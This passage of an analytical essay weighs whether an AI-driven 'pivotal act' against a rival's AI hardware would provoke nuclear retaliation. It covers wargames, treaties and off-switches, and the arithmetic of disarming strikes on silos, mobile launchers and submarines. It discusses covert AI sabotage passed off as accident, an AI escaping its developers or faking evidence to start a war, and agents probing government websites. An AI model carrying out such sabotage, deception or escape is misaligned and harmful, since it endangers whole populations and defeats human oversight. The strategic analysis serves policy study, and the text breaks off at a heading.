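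But vulnerable teams knew only that an attack on their NC3 was possible, and never saw one happen. There was no opposing team or simulated response, so a team that bombed the neighbor's missiles did not face the consequences. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be. The game's two states were equals fighting over territory, whereas the victim of a pivotal act would face a rival with a large and perhaps permanent advantage. About 71 percent of the players were American, and only 16 percent claimed nuclear expertise, although most were senior professionals in some field.

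### Games about the AI race

Games about AI itself have stakes closer to those of a pivotal act. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies. The game's developers reported in 2024 that, in the game, governments sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI when they think they are falling behind. The developers have become more concerned about this over time. Chip supply disruptions slowed progress in the game but did not stop it, and they made the competition less stable.

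RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether the United States or China would attack the other's AI program. RAND designed it to explore what would lead either side to use cyberattacks or military force, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks players accept, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND calls its findings from early plays initial observations and hypotheses. The game can therefore suggest how a crisis might start, but it is too early to use it to estimate how often a crisis would turn nuclear.

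In other RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The same beliefs that make a government consider a pivotal act could make its victim respond quickly and with less internal debate.

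RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. Players, including former federal officials, acted as American policymakers in a scenario where China ran an influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify who was responsible and choose a response in time, because protests, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. They also worried that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be too weak.

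Attribution was also a central problem in the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, where participants advised the president after rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. The victims of a pivotal act might see something similar. If attribution is slow, leaders could have time to calm down, or they could blame a rival on weak evidence. The exercises do not show which outcome is more likely.

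Most wargames cannot support precise conclusions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, and that most of the supposedly analytic games it reviewed lacked adequate statistical tests or enough control runs. The players, the people running the game and the rules can all affect the result. Schneider and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using many teams and random assignment, but this design left out a live opponent.

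### Simulations played by language models

Researchers can run far more wargames with language models as players, but those games can be a poor guide to human behavior. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. In Schneider and colleagues' second crisis, 9 percent of the human teams did so. The scenarios and rules differed, so the gap does not measure how much more aggressive the models were.

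A model's choice to launch shows how that model responds to a particular prompt and set of rules, not what a president would do. The model has no family in a city that might be hit and no political career to lose, and nobody will hold it responsible. AI Frontiers notes that it also has no data on fighting a nuclear war to learn from. Researchers could still use such simulations to find features of a crisis worth testing on people, for example by varying whether the attacked state knows who attacked it.

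The results would matter more directly if governments let models make nuclear decisions or relied heavily on their advice. An AI Frontiers article argues that leaders will not do this, because they trust their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The article's larger concern is how human leaders behave under pressure, since they tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous options American officials considered came up in the first days, and the officials had time to reject them.

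## Whether a pivotal act could avoid nuclear escalation

Most attackers in the historical cases wanted something modest, like a strip of land or fewer bombers overhead. An actor planning a pivotal act wants far more, so it would have to lower *w*, the chance that the victim's leaders decide to retaliate, by how it carries out the act. It could hide its role, avoid killing anyone, finish before anyone can respond, destroy its own AI as well, promise to go no further, or get the victim's consent in advance. All of these could help, but some are incompatible with each other.

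### Secrecy and apparent accidents

Leaders cannot retaliate for an attack they don't know about. In the best case, the sabotage would stay secret: China's training runs would keep producing disappointing models, its engineers would blame their own methods, and investors would lose interest. An AI much better than people at engineering might manage this for a while.

The more projects sabotage disables, the harder it is to pass off as an accident. Suppose each of ten large Chinese projects has a 20 percent chance of failing in a given year for ordinary reasons. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail in the same year about once in ten million years. A flaw in a widely used chip or program could bring down every project by accident, but it would probably hit American projects too. Investigators would soon notice which country's projects still worked and suspect the state that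 benefited, even without technical evidence.

The operation also has to stay secret for as long as the ban lasts. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a defector, a leak or an engineer's chance discovery exposes it, the attacker has only a 35 percent chance of keeping it hidden for ten years. Late discovery might be less dangerous than early discovery, because leaders who have already gone six years without the lost capability have less reason to start a nuclear war over it. But they would also learn that a rival had had access to some of their best-guarded computers for all that time, and they would have to consider whether it had access to their NC3 too.

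### Sparing lives and acting fast

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who opposes pivotal acts, describes one in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that uses tiny robots to find and destroy the hardware AI depends on without directly harming anyone. The targeted state's leaders would face less public anger than after a missile strike, and most published nuclear policies would not clearly cover the attack. People might still die indirectly, since hospitals and power companies use some of the same hardware. If a missile-warning network also used it, the robots could disable that network by accident.

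Even if nobody died, leaders would judge the attacker by what else it could do. Robots that can find every GPU in China could presumably also find missile launchers or members of the government. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*, that a laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that it would be "correctly perceived as an existential threat to existing states." This is a strong reason to doubt that a harmless act would calm anyone, since the attacker's restraint in one act is little evidence of what it will do next.

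A fast act could help avoid escalation because leaders should accept little risk of nuclear war once they have nothing left to defend. In the best case, the act would be over within an hour and nothing else would happen. But if it stalled halfway, the target state would still have half its chips and a good reason to threaten nuclear war to save them. A fast act would also confront officers with an hour of sudden, unexplained failures, which is roughly what they would expect at the start of a disarming first strike. A slower act would give officers time to investigate, but it would also give their leaders time to issue threats.

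### Destroying the attacker's own AI as well

A state that destroyed its own GPUs along with everyone else's would have no AI lead to exploit, so other states would have less reason to expect conquest. They would also find it more plausible that the destruction was an accident. If the United States did this, it would destroy roughly seven times as much American computing power as Chinese, which few governments would see as a normal way to seek dominance.

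The victims would still have to believe that the attacker had deleted the AI that carried out the act. The attacker would have a strong motive to keep a copy, because without it nobody could stop the next project, and the act might only have delayed everyone by a few years. But if the attacker kept the AI to enforce the ban, the victims would have the same reason to fear the attacker as before.

Even if an attack destroyed every country's AI projects equally, the state with the best access to chip factories would recover first. Attacking every project would also create more victims, including nuclear-armed states that had little AI and were not part of the race, and any of them might retaliate.

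### Promising to go no further

An attacker could announce what it had destroyed and why, and say that it would now stop. Iran did something similar after its attack on Israel in April 2024, and Israel's response was small. But Iran could not have conquered Israel, which made its message easier to believe. The same message would be harder to believe from a state with an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, because that state might be able to conquer its target.

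A conqueror would also promise restraint, to keep its victim calm. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that the attacker means to conquer them. An attacker with limited aims might promise restraint 95 percent of the time, and a conqueror 90 percent of the time. After hearing the promise, China's leaders should still put the chance of conquest at about 29 percent.

To change their minds, the attacker would have to do something a conqueror would rarely do, such as pulling back its bombers and submarines or letting Chinese inspectors into its data centers. If 80 percent of limited attackers would do this but only 10 percent of conquerors would, the chance of conquest would fall to about 5 percent. That would be a large improvement, but the attacker would have to lower its guard just when it most feared retaliation. It would also have to admit responsibility, so it could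 not also rely on secrecy.

### Blame for an attack by an AI

If an American laboratory's AI attacked Chinese data centers, China's leaders would have to consider whether the American government had ordered the attack, the laboratory had acted alone, the AI had escaped its developers' control, or a third country had stolen it. If the AI had escaped, retaliating against the United States would make little sense, since harm to American cities would probably not deter it. The two governments would also have a reason to work together against it.

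In 2026, according to AP, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) probed American government websites. OpenAI disclosed the incidents itself. They are a small and very imperfect precedent for a pivotal act, because the company and the websites were in the same country and no foreign government had to decide whether to retaliate. But such incidents make it easier to believe a government that says its laboratory's AI acted without orders, which would help that government whether it was telling the truth about an accident or lying about an attack.

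The pattern of damage would affect which explanation China's leaders believed. An escaped AI that wrecked data centers in both countries might look like a common enemy, while one that wrecked only Chinese data centers would look like an American weapon. China's leaders might also hold Washington responsible for failing to control a company on its territory, even if they accepted that nobody had ordered the attack.

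A victim could fail to identify its attacker, or it could blame the wrong state. Kreps and colleagues note that covert attacks weaken deterrence by punishment, because a victim needs to know whom to punish. This might encourage an attacker. But the victim's leaders could respond by deciding in advance to blame their main rival for any large AI attack, which would make an accident that looked like an attack much more dangerous.

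### Enforcing a ban at the risk of nuclear war

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down their large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs, and to treat preventing human extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

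Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten noncompliant countries with nuclear weapons. His *Time* article instead calls for conventional airstrikes to enforce an agreement, and acknowledges that the target might escalate. The plan differs from a pivotal act because the enforcing states would also give up large training runs.

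The argument depends heavily on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Suppose an airstrike has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a quarter of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the airstrike would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if AI development continues, so he could easily accept the risk of war. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 1 percent could not, because the airstrike could reduce that risk by at most 1 percentage point.

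Critics also doubt that the threat would work. If China told the United States to close its AI laboratories within six months or face airstrikes, American leaders would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite more ultimatums. They might hide their data centers and speed up research. The threat would then have raised the risk of nuclear war while leaving the risk from AI the same or worse. An AI trying to cause a war could also fake evidence of a secret GPU cluster in a nuclear-armed country.

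One defense of Yudkowsky is that treaties are sometimes backed by force and that he was only being honest about it. The defense is reasonable if most major powers have joined and the holdout is a small state with no nuclear weapons, but much weaker if the holdout is China, Russia or the United States. A world that took AI seriously enough to risk nuclear war could also use other tools, such as sanctions and control of the chip supply, long before anyone sent bombers.

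### Objections to acting alone

Critch agrees with advocates of pivotal acts that AGI could cause human extinction and that someone will probably build an unsafe version if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that the laboratory will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible, and some of them can help bring in regulation.

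Critch also thinks that even planning a pivotal act does harm. Other companies would learn of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and safety, and race harder. The team planning the act would feel pressure to use its AI quickly, before competitors could stop it. Critch is writing about companies, but the danger is greater between nuclear-armed states. If Chinese spies found such a plan at an American laboratory, China would have a reason to attack first, and its leaders would know whom to blame if their data centers later failed.

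Critch supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build them. His examples of an emergency include "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely." If that nation had nuclear weapons, it might still retaliate, because its leaders might not care much whether a company or an international body had disabled their data centers.

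Christiano rejects the search for a single decisive act. He expects AI to improve gradually, with many systems contributing to research before any could overpower the world. Well-behaved AI systems could then lower the risk by advancing safety research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up opportunities that a dangerous AI might exploit to grow. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly and effectively governments would respond to a developer that tried to take over the world covertly. He states most of these disagreements without arguing at length, and he concedes that an agreement not to build powerful AI would be hard to reach.

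Supporters of pivotal acts mostly reply that the alternatives are worse. A commenter on Critch's post says that people who want a laboratory to act alone are more pessimistic about persuading institutions such as the United Nations, rather than making a logical mistake. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter writes. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch answers that many people and institutions could change the world's course together, which would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. A commenter on that follow-up summarizes Yudkowsky as denying that Critch's example, an "AI immune system," avoids steps that are politically unthinkable today.

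The speed of AI progress explains much of this disagreement. If one laboratory suddenly gained a vast lead, it might have only weeks to act, which is too little time for any government to negotiate a treaty. Gradual progress would leave more time for persuasion, and rivals would also have AI strong enough to detect or resist an attack. In either case, Critch and Christiano have the better argument on nuclear escalation, because pessimism about governments is no reason to expect them to tolerate an attack. Yudkowsky could grant this and still prefer a pivotal act if he thought the only alternative was extinction.

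### A treaty that permits attacks

If China had agreed in advance that other states could disable an illegal Chinese data center, its leaders would know what the attackers wanted and why. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to draft such an arrangement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

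MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main limits. Members would have to report any training run that used more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and could not carry out one above 10²⁴. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Members could ask for inspections at short notice, and a state would have to give 12 months' warning before leaving.

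The version of *Article XII* on the website of a book about the danger covers the use of force. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project or destroy its hardware. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate for a "measured" attack or treat it as a provocation.

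These rules would make a promise of limited aims more believable, because the attacker would have accepted the limits years earlier. They would work worst in the most dangerous case, when the suspect is the United States or China. Those two countries would initially make up the council that runs the agreement, and it decides by unanimous consent, so the suspect could apparently block an inspection or a ruling against itself. The other country would have to decide alone whether to attack. The suspect's leaders would judge for themselves whether the attack was "measured," and they might give little weight to an agreement signed ten years earlier.

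The article also permits attacks on states that never joined. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has lived with those exceptions, but MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could be catastrophic. Any of these four states could refuse to join a ban on AI and threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who tried to enforce it.

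Verification is another obstacle. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly, because the military and civilian versions are often identical and inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognizable, for example by running them on distinct hardware. This might reduce entanglement, since an attacker could more easily avoid military computers and the victim could see that it had, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

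Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more hopeful about cooperation. In their illustration of how supporters of racing see the choice, two states that hold back get payoffs of 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and a state that races alone gets 4 while the other gets nothing. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. They argue that this leaves out much of the danger to the winner, including preventive war. If that danger cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, each state would do best to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. A treaty would then mainly have to provide reassurance, which is easier than forcing states to act against their own interests.

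### Off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of jointly controlled off-switches for destabilizing AI projects. Each government could stop a data center without bombing it, and the government whose data center was stopped would know exactly what had happened. An off-switch also would not affect warning radars or power plants. Of all the ways to disable a rival's AI, this might be the least likely to start a nuclear war.

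Much would depend on who could use the switch to shut down the chips. If both governments had to agree, a state that broke the rules could protect itself by refusing. If either could act alone, each could shut down a large part of the other's economy during an unrelated crisis, for example over Taiwan. If each government with a switch had a 2 percent chance per year of using it by mistake or in bad faith, the yearly risk would be about 4 percent with two governments and about 17 percent with nine. A switch that only paused the chips for a few days would do less harm. Secret data centers built without the switch would not be affected.

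### Removing the reason to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which he presents as the opposite of MAIM. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also calls for better intelligence on rival AI programs and continued investment to avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants a society that can withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. He compares this to the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack.

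Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country gains total control all at once. Leaders would then have less reason to gamble on a preventive war. He concedes that this could change if a clear threshold appeared and one side suddenly faced strategic defeat. A promise not to attack would be weakest at that point. Both countries would also keep building more powerful AI under the plan, which Yudkowsky would regard as the main danger.

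Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it down. They call this strategy "AGI Rideout." The defenses are meant to leave even an opponent with better AI little to gain from aggression. If China did the same, either side could lose the race without expecting to be conquered, and both would have less reason to carry out a pivotal act or to answer one with nuclear weapons.

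Resilience could be dangerous because a determined attacker would have to use more force. A rival might also see hardened data centers as preparation for a bid for dominance. But a state that can recover is under less pressure to retaliate at once. It also does not need anyone else's consent to build resilience, as it would for a treaty.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China took a small step toward better communication in September 2026, when they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers only to AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

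Progress by November was limited. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments had started the dialogue and were setting up the channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after their talks.

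A more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, is that the governments may not have the information they would need to share. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies.

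If an American company's AI accidentally escaped and began damaging Chinese networks, American officials could use a direct channel to Chinese officials to explain what they knew, help stop the AI and make clear that no missiles were coming. China's leaders would have more reason to believe them if both sides had already reported smaller incidents honestly. An attacker could also use the channel to pass off a pivotal act as an accident. If China discovered the lie, its leaders might ignore the next warning even if it was true.

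## Finding and destroying nuclear forces before they are used

An attacker that cannot count on the victim's restraint could try to destroy the victim's nuclear weapons before the victim can use them. This would lower *c*, the chance that the victim can carry out a decision to retaliate. Blocking launch orders or intercepting missiles in flight could also lower *c*, and both would be easier if only a few weapons were left.

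*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) gives three physical reasons why a disarming first strike is hard. Nuclear weapons are small, so a state can hide them. Each one is so destructive that the attacker has to find nearly all of them. And a weapon that survives will probably reach its target, because missile defenses let some weapons through.

### Why states spread out their weapons

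States protect their arsenals through hardening, concealment and redundancy, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press summarize their own research. A missile in a reinforced underground silo can launch within minutes, but its location is known. A missile on a truck can be hidden, but it is easy to destroy once found. Submarines are the hardest to find but also the hardest to send orders to. Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, but they can take off on warning and turn back if the warning was false.

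The figures below are rounded from public estimates made in 2025, and they are least certain for China.

| | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | About 130 | About 350 new silos, many still empty | 400 |
| Long-range missiles on trucks | About 200 | More than 100 | None |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 60 to 70 | About 20 | About 65 |

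Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States has no truck-launched nuclear missiles because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons on their highways. The United Kingdom relies only on submarines for its nuclear force.

An attacker facing all four types has to solve several unrelated problems at almost the same time. A breakthrough in finding submarines, for example, would not help it destroy silos. Attacking silos also takes many warheads. Aiming two at each American silo missile would take 800, more than China's whole stockpile. The United States has enough warheads to aim two at every Chinese silo, but it would waste many on empty silos unless it knew which ones held missiles.

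### The five steps of an attack

For each weapon, the attacker has to complete a chain of five steps, and a failure at any step saves the weapon.

| Step | What the attacker has to do | How AI could help | What AI would still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice something that might be a weapon | Pick faint signals out of noise | A sensor in the right place |
| Identify | Tell the weapon from a decoy or an ordinary vehicle | Compare many kinds of data | A measurable difference between them |
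| Track | Know where the weapon is until the strike arrives | Steer sensors and predict movements | Frequent or constant coverage |
| Reach | Get there before the weapon moves or launches | Coordinate the strike | Travel time |
| Destroy | Do enough damage | Help design more accurate weapons | Enough weapons that work |

Destroying a weapon requires all five steps in the chain to work, so small failure rates add up. If each step works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 95 percent of the time, and about five of 100 weapons survive. If AI finds every weapon, making the first three steps perfect, but reaching and destroying the target each work 95 percent of the time, about ten of 100 weapons still survive.

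### Silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so AI can add little to the first three steps beyond guessing which silos are empty. Attackers have improved mainly at the last step, and almost none of that improvement needed modern AI. Lieber and Press estimate in their Belfer Center summary that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that the chance is now about 90 percent because submarines can determine their own position more accurately and missiles have better guidance.

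Land-based missiles have improved less. Press calculates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. At that rate, about five of Russia's 130 silo missiles would survive. In the past, a third warhead would not have helped much, because the first explosions could destroy or deflect later warheads. Press argues that greater accuracy has largely removed this problem.

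Better accuracy would also let a strike kill fewer people. Halving a warhead's typical miss distance lets a weapon with an eighth of the explosive power destroy the same target, and Press expects that attackers will increasingly be able to destroy hard targets with conventional weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that a strike with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people where a Cold War strike would have killed millions. Leaders might consider such a strike even if they would refuse to order one that killed millions.

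The harder problem with silos is travel time. A state that launches on warning could fire its silo-based missiles in the half hour or so that an attacker's missile takes to arrive from another continent. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, which might be too little time for leaders to decide whether to launch. But the attacker would have to move its submarines into position without alarming anyone.

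### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers at known bases in peacetime, as Pimpale explains in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* In a crisis, crews drive the launchers away and hide them, and the attacker has to complete every step of the chain.

AI is well suited to the detection and identification steps. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing can also help train a system to recognize them. Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that big-data analysis, computer vision and drones are making the hunt for mobile missiles "faster, cheaper, and better."

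Tracking leaves less room for error, because a truck driving at 60 kilometers per hour can be anywhere within 30 kilometers of its last known position after half an hour. That is an area of about 2,800 square kilometers, compared with about 80 after five minutes. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. The area grows with the square of the truck's speed, so doubling the speed forces the attacker to search or bombard four times as much ground. Winter-Levy therefore counts faster trucks among the simple ways to make a first strike much more difficult.

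The truck can also keep moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. Sending the missile the truck's new position during the flight would help, but Press notes that American nuclear missiles and bombs generally do not rely on outside signals. A weapon that can receive signals gives an enemy a way to interfere with it.

Defenders have cheap ways to interrupt an attacker's tracking of mobile launchers. Lalwani lists nets over roads, tunnels, decoy vehicles, and short drives at night or under cloud. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites that are looking for its launchers. A commander can make a launcher's route impossible to predict by choosing it with a coin flip, and the attacker would then have to watch the launcher the whole way. Fearon uses the coin flip as an example of something that even superintelligence could not foresee, because the information it would need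 isn't available.

Even a weak opponent can make its forces hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think better satellites, drones and data processing have improved the odds of finding mobile forces since then, but they still call it a major challenge.

### Submarines

Winter-Levy writes that submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar and most other signals, and engineers design submarines to be quiet. They are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

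An attacker with much better AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as underwater microphones, magnetic sensors, and satellite radar that detects surface wakes. Pimpale adds that satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather. He concedes that both kinds of satellite would reveal a submarine only temporarily, and that underwater drones would have to follow it. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work across whole oceans. Most drones have limited endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. Russia and China could also sabotage the sensors in waters near their coasts, where their submarines usually operate.

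Here AI would help most with detection and with making drones more independent, but it could not supply sensors where the attacker has none. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, points out that an attacker who knew a submarine's position only roughly would have to use many warheads to cover a large area of ocean. This would be harder for China than for the United States because China has a smaller stockpile.

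Submarines may not always be safe. Lieber and Press say that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic-missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to the Soviet submarines being noisy and having to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but he denies that the United States was ever able to carry out a complete disarming strike. Lalwani and Winter-Levy cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

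Missing a submarine is also worse than missing a missile truck, because a submarine carries more warheads. Winter-Levy says it could carry as many as 200, although that is near the upper limit for an American submarine and far above what a Chinese one carries. If four submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at least one survived.

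### Bombers

Finding bombers at their home airfields takes little AI, and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bases showed that a much weaker state can destroy some of them. But bombers on alert can move to other airfields or stay in the air, and the attacker then needs radar coverage, fighters and missiles to stop them. AI could help coordinate that defense. Bombers take hours to reach a distant target, which gives the attacker more time, but Fearon notes that a state could also hide or bury weapons to load onto bombers later.

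### Cheaper sensors and missiles

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Press's later work describes several changes in sensing that reinforce each other. States now use more kinds of sensors on more kinds of vehicles, and some sensors watch a site continuously, while older ones took occasional pictures. Continuous data reveals an enemy's habits in peacetime, which makes its forces easier to follow in a crisis.

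Pimpale also argues that cost has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike, since the attacker would need huge numbers of satellites, drones and missiles. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading state could build them cheaply while its rival's costs stayed the same. If the rival then added 100 launchers, the attacker could track and target them for less than the rival had spent building them. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI will be able to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten.

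Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving than a factor of ten. He uses the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by about half to 70 percent, or a factor of two to a little over three. A factor of ten would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale notes that some parts are expensive mainly because of engineering and testing. A device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost a few thousand. AI could therefore reduce production costs considerably too, but companies would still have to pay for welding, materials and launches.

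Lieber and Press write that states can still deploy nuclear forces in ways that protect them from a disarming strike, and they expect weaker states with small arsenals to struggle most. This is compatible with Fearon's view that a state with well-prepared forces can keep its ability to retaliate. The disagreement is mainly about how much effort that will take and whether a state far behind in AI could keep up.

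### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a state has *n* launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*. The average number of survivors is *n*(1 − *p*), and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*. With 100 launchers and *p* at 0.99, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 percent.

| Launchers | Average survivors at *p* = 0.99 | Chance that none survives | *p* needed for a 90% chance of none |
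|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.9895 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.9989 |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 0.9996 |

To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.89 percent against each. That rate covers the whole chain of five steps, so if the steps were equally reliable, each would have to work about 99.98 percent of the time.

The calculation also shows why small arsenals are more vulnerable. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a good chance of destroying all of them if there are ten, but almost no chance if there are 300. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly predicts that the smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm than Russia or China. But it expresses low confidence that any state could overcome nuclear deterrence through counterforce alone, even with a large technological lead.

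An attacker might accept one or two surviving weapons if it expected to intercept them, or if its leaders were willing to lose a city. The numbers in the table apply to an attacker that wants to prevent any retaliation.

### One mistake that saves many launchers

The outcomes would probably not be independent, because the same AI, satellites and intelligence would guide every part of the attack. Suppose the attacker's AI has learned to tell launchers from decoys, but there is a 10 percent chance that the victim has found a disguise the AI does not recognize. If the victim has found one, the attacker mistakes 20 of the 100 real launchers for decoys and ignores them. If it has not, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.9999.

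The attacker then has about an 89 percent chance of destroying every launcher and a 10 percent chance of leaving 20 or more. Its average chance of destroying any given launcher is 98 percent. Someone who knew only that average and assumed that each launcher's survival was independent of the others' would calculate a 13 percent chance of complete success and consider 20 survivors practically impossible. The shared mistake makes both outcomes more likely than that calculation suggests.

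Extra warheads would not solve this problem. They help when a missile misses or fails to explode, but the attacker won't aim any at a launcher it mistakes for a plywood decoy. Even perfect missiles would raise the chance of complete success only to 90 percent. Other shared failures could have similar effects. A software fault could affect every missile of one type, or a spy could reveal the plan, leading the defender to hide every launcher on the same night.

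Decoys can also use up an attacker's warheads when the attacker knows they exist. If a state hid 100 real launchers among 900 decoys, an AI that flagged 95 percent of the real launchers and 10 percent of the decoys would list 95 launchers and 90 decoys and miss the other five launchers. Attacking everything on the list with two warheads each would take 370 warheads. Attacking all 1,000 vehicles the same way would take 2,000, more than half of the American stockpile.

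The defender has to make the decoys convincing, which is the expensive part. An inflatable truck might fool a camera but not a radar, and a decoy that never leaves its shed might stand out among launchers that go on patrol. Defenders can use AI to make decoys more realistic. Winter-Levy says a state could also protect its submarines by playing recordings of submarine noise through an underwater loudspeaker.

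### Whether AI could see through deception

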